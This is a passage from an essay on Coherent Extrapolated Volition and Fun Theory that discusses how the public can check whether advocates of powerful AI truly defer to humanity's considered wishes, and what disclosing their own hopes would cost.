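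These answers are specific enough to dispute. Someone who wants a wise machine to take care of everything, for example, will dislike the emphasis on self-reliance. Yudkowsky also tried to show people who value hardship that the present world isn't ideal even by their own standards. He wrote that losing both legs because another driver crashed into you doesn't seem good for a person. He only had to describe clear improvements on the present, which is much easier than describing the best possible world.

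The essays appeal to the reader's own judgement about what she would want, on reflection, for herself and others, and she can disagree. Yudkowsky didn't propose to write the essays into an AI's goals, so under CEV they could affect the outcome only by changing people's minds, as a novel or a sermon might. If he had, readers who disagreed would have been subject to them anyway.

In January 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky published a story called *Failed Utopia #4-2*, in which a superintelligence sends men and women to different planets and gives them specially made partners. He meant this world to be a failure, but readers argued about how bad it was. If he had written a rule against such worlds into a machine, he might not have found out that some people wanted to live in one.

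Fun Theory leaves some fair questions unanswered. It says much more about what makes a life enjoyable than about who should own things, who should govern, or how to settle disputes between people who enjoy different lives. A legislator might agree with nearly all of it and still not know how much political power its author thinks a machine should have.

### What outsiders can check

Legislators, donors and everyone else who can't read an advocate's mind have to judge him by what he publishes and does.

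A modest advocate can publish a provisional answer that is specific enough for someone to reject. "People should flourish" is too vague, because almost nobody would object. Yudkowsky's remarks on infants are more useful. He considered an AI that follows each individual's extrapolated wishes separately. A six-month-old baby doesn't yet have the adult idea that it will grow into an ordinary human being, so he worried that an AI guided only by the baby's own mind might turn it into some strange kind of super-infant, leaving its parents bereft. He thought building this would be like following a philosophy off a cliff. But he added that future humanity might disagree with him, and that if it did, the majority of extrapolated wishes would correct his mistake.

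He says there what he believes and who could overrule him, so a reader can see both his conviction and his modesty. An evasive advocate tends to say only who could overrule him, without saying what he believes.

An advocate can also make near-term commitments that others could see him break. One example is Yudkowsky's limit on how many procedures the programmers may try, provided outsiders can count the attempts. Soares thinks that whoever controls powerful AI should end the immediate danger before making any lasting decision about the future. A company that publicly adopted this rule would plainly break it by signing a permanent agreement to divide up other star systems while the danger remained. Arbital suggests setting up such commitments, along with checks and balances, before anyone has the machine. A promise to follow humanity's considered wishes eventually is much weaker, because it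 has no deadline after which outsiders could say the advocate had broken it.

An advocate who accepts only the results he already likes isn't deferring, but whether he would accept others is the hardest thing to check, because no procedure has produced any results yet. In Yudkowsky's comparison of America in 1800 and 2000, even an abolitionist from 1800 would probably recoil from marriages between black and white people, and might wonder whether abolition was a mistake if it led to them.

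But nobody should have to accept every result. Arbital proposes giving the project's contributors a veto in case 90% of humanity, after as much reflection as anyone likes, would want a world where they could own artificial people as slaves and torture them. The AI would extrapolate everyone's wishes, then those of the contributors alone, weighted by how much each had contributed. The contributors' extrapolated selves could accept or reject the general result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' extrapolated selves rejected the second result too, the system would shut down.

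This veto limits the advocates' modesty quite severely. They would defer to humanity unless its decision was so bad that they wished they had never built the machine, and the largest contributors would have the most say in judging that. The limit seems reasonable, since hardly anyone would want to help create a world of slaves. It is also public, so an outsider can ask what else would make the contributors vote no. They could publish a list. A list of only slavery and torture would reassure most people, but if it also included organised religion or private property, the contributors would be deferring about much less than they claimed.

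An evasive advocate could fake these signs by inventing a harmless guess, choosing promises he never meant to break, and keeping his real list to himself. That would take more effort than saying that humanity should decide, and it would give his critics more chances to catch him.

### What disclosure costs

An honest advocate may still have good reasons to keep quiet. Soares left CEV out of his essay because, in his experience, many people hear it as one more political opinion about the future, with "some weird technologist green" joining the blues, reds and oranges. If people react like that to a procedure, they will probably react more strongly to a description of how its inventor hopes everyone will live.

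A published guess may also anchor other people's thinking. If the head of an AI company tells her staff what a good future looks like, many of them will start from her picture and adjust it a little, even if she asks them to think for themselves. The company might then mistake their agreement for evidence that she is right. She could reduce the problem by asking everyone to write down their own hopes before seeing hers, and by publishing the whole collection, including the disagreements. This helps less with the public, who will mostly hear about her hopes because she is famous.

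Disclosure can also start the quarrel that deferral was meant to prevent. If programmers say they expect religion to fade, believers may be as tempted to interfere as the terrorists Yudkowsky imagines. Both this danger and the risk of anchoring grow with the speaker's influence, yet the public has most reason to question the people with the most influence.

Builders who keep quiet about what they expect CEV to do may only delay the conflict. A Catholic who supports CEV because it seems neutral, and learns years later that its builders had always expected it to do away with her faith, will be angrier than if they had told her at the start. By then she may also be unable to withdraw her support.
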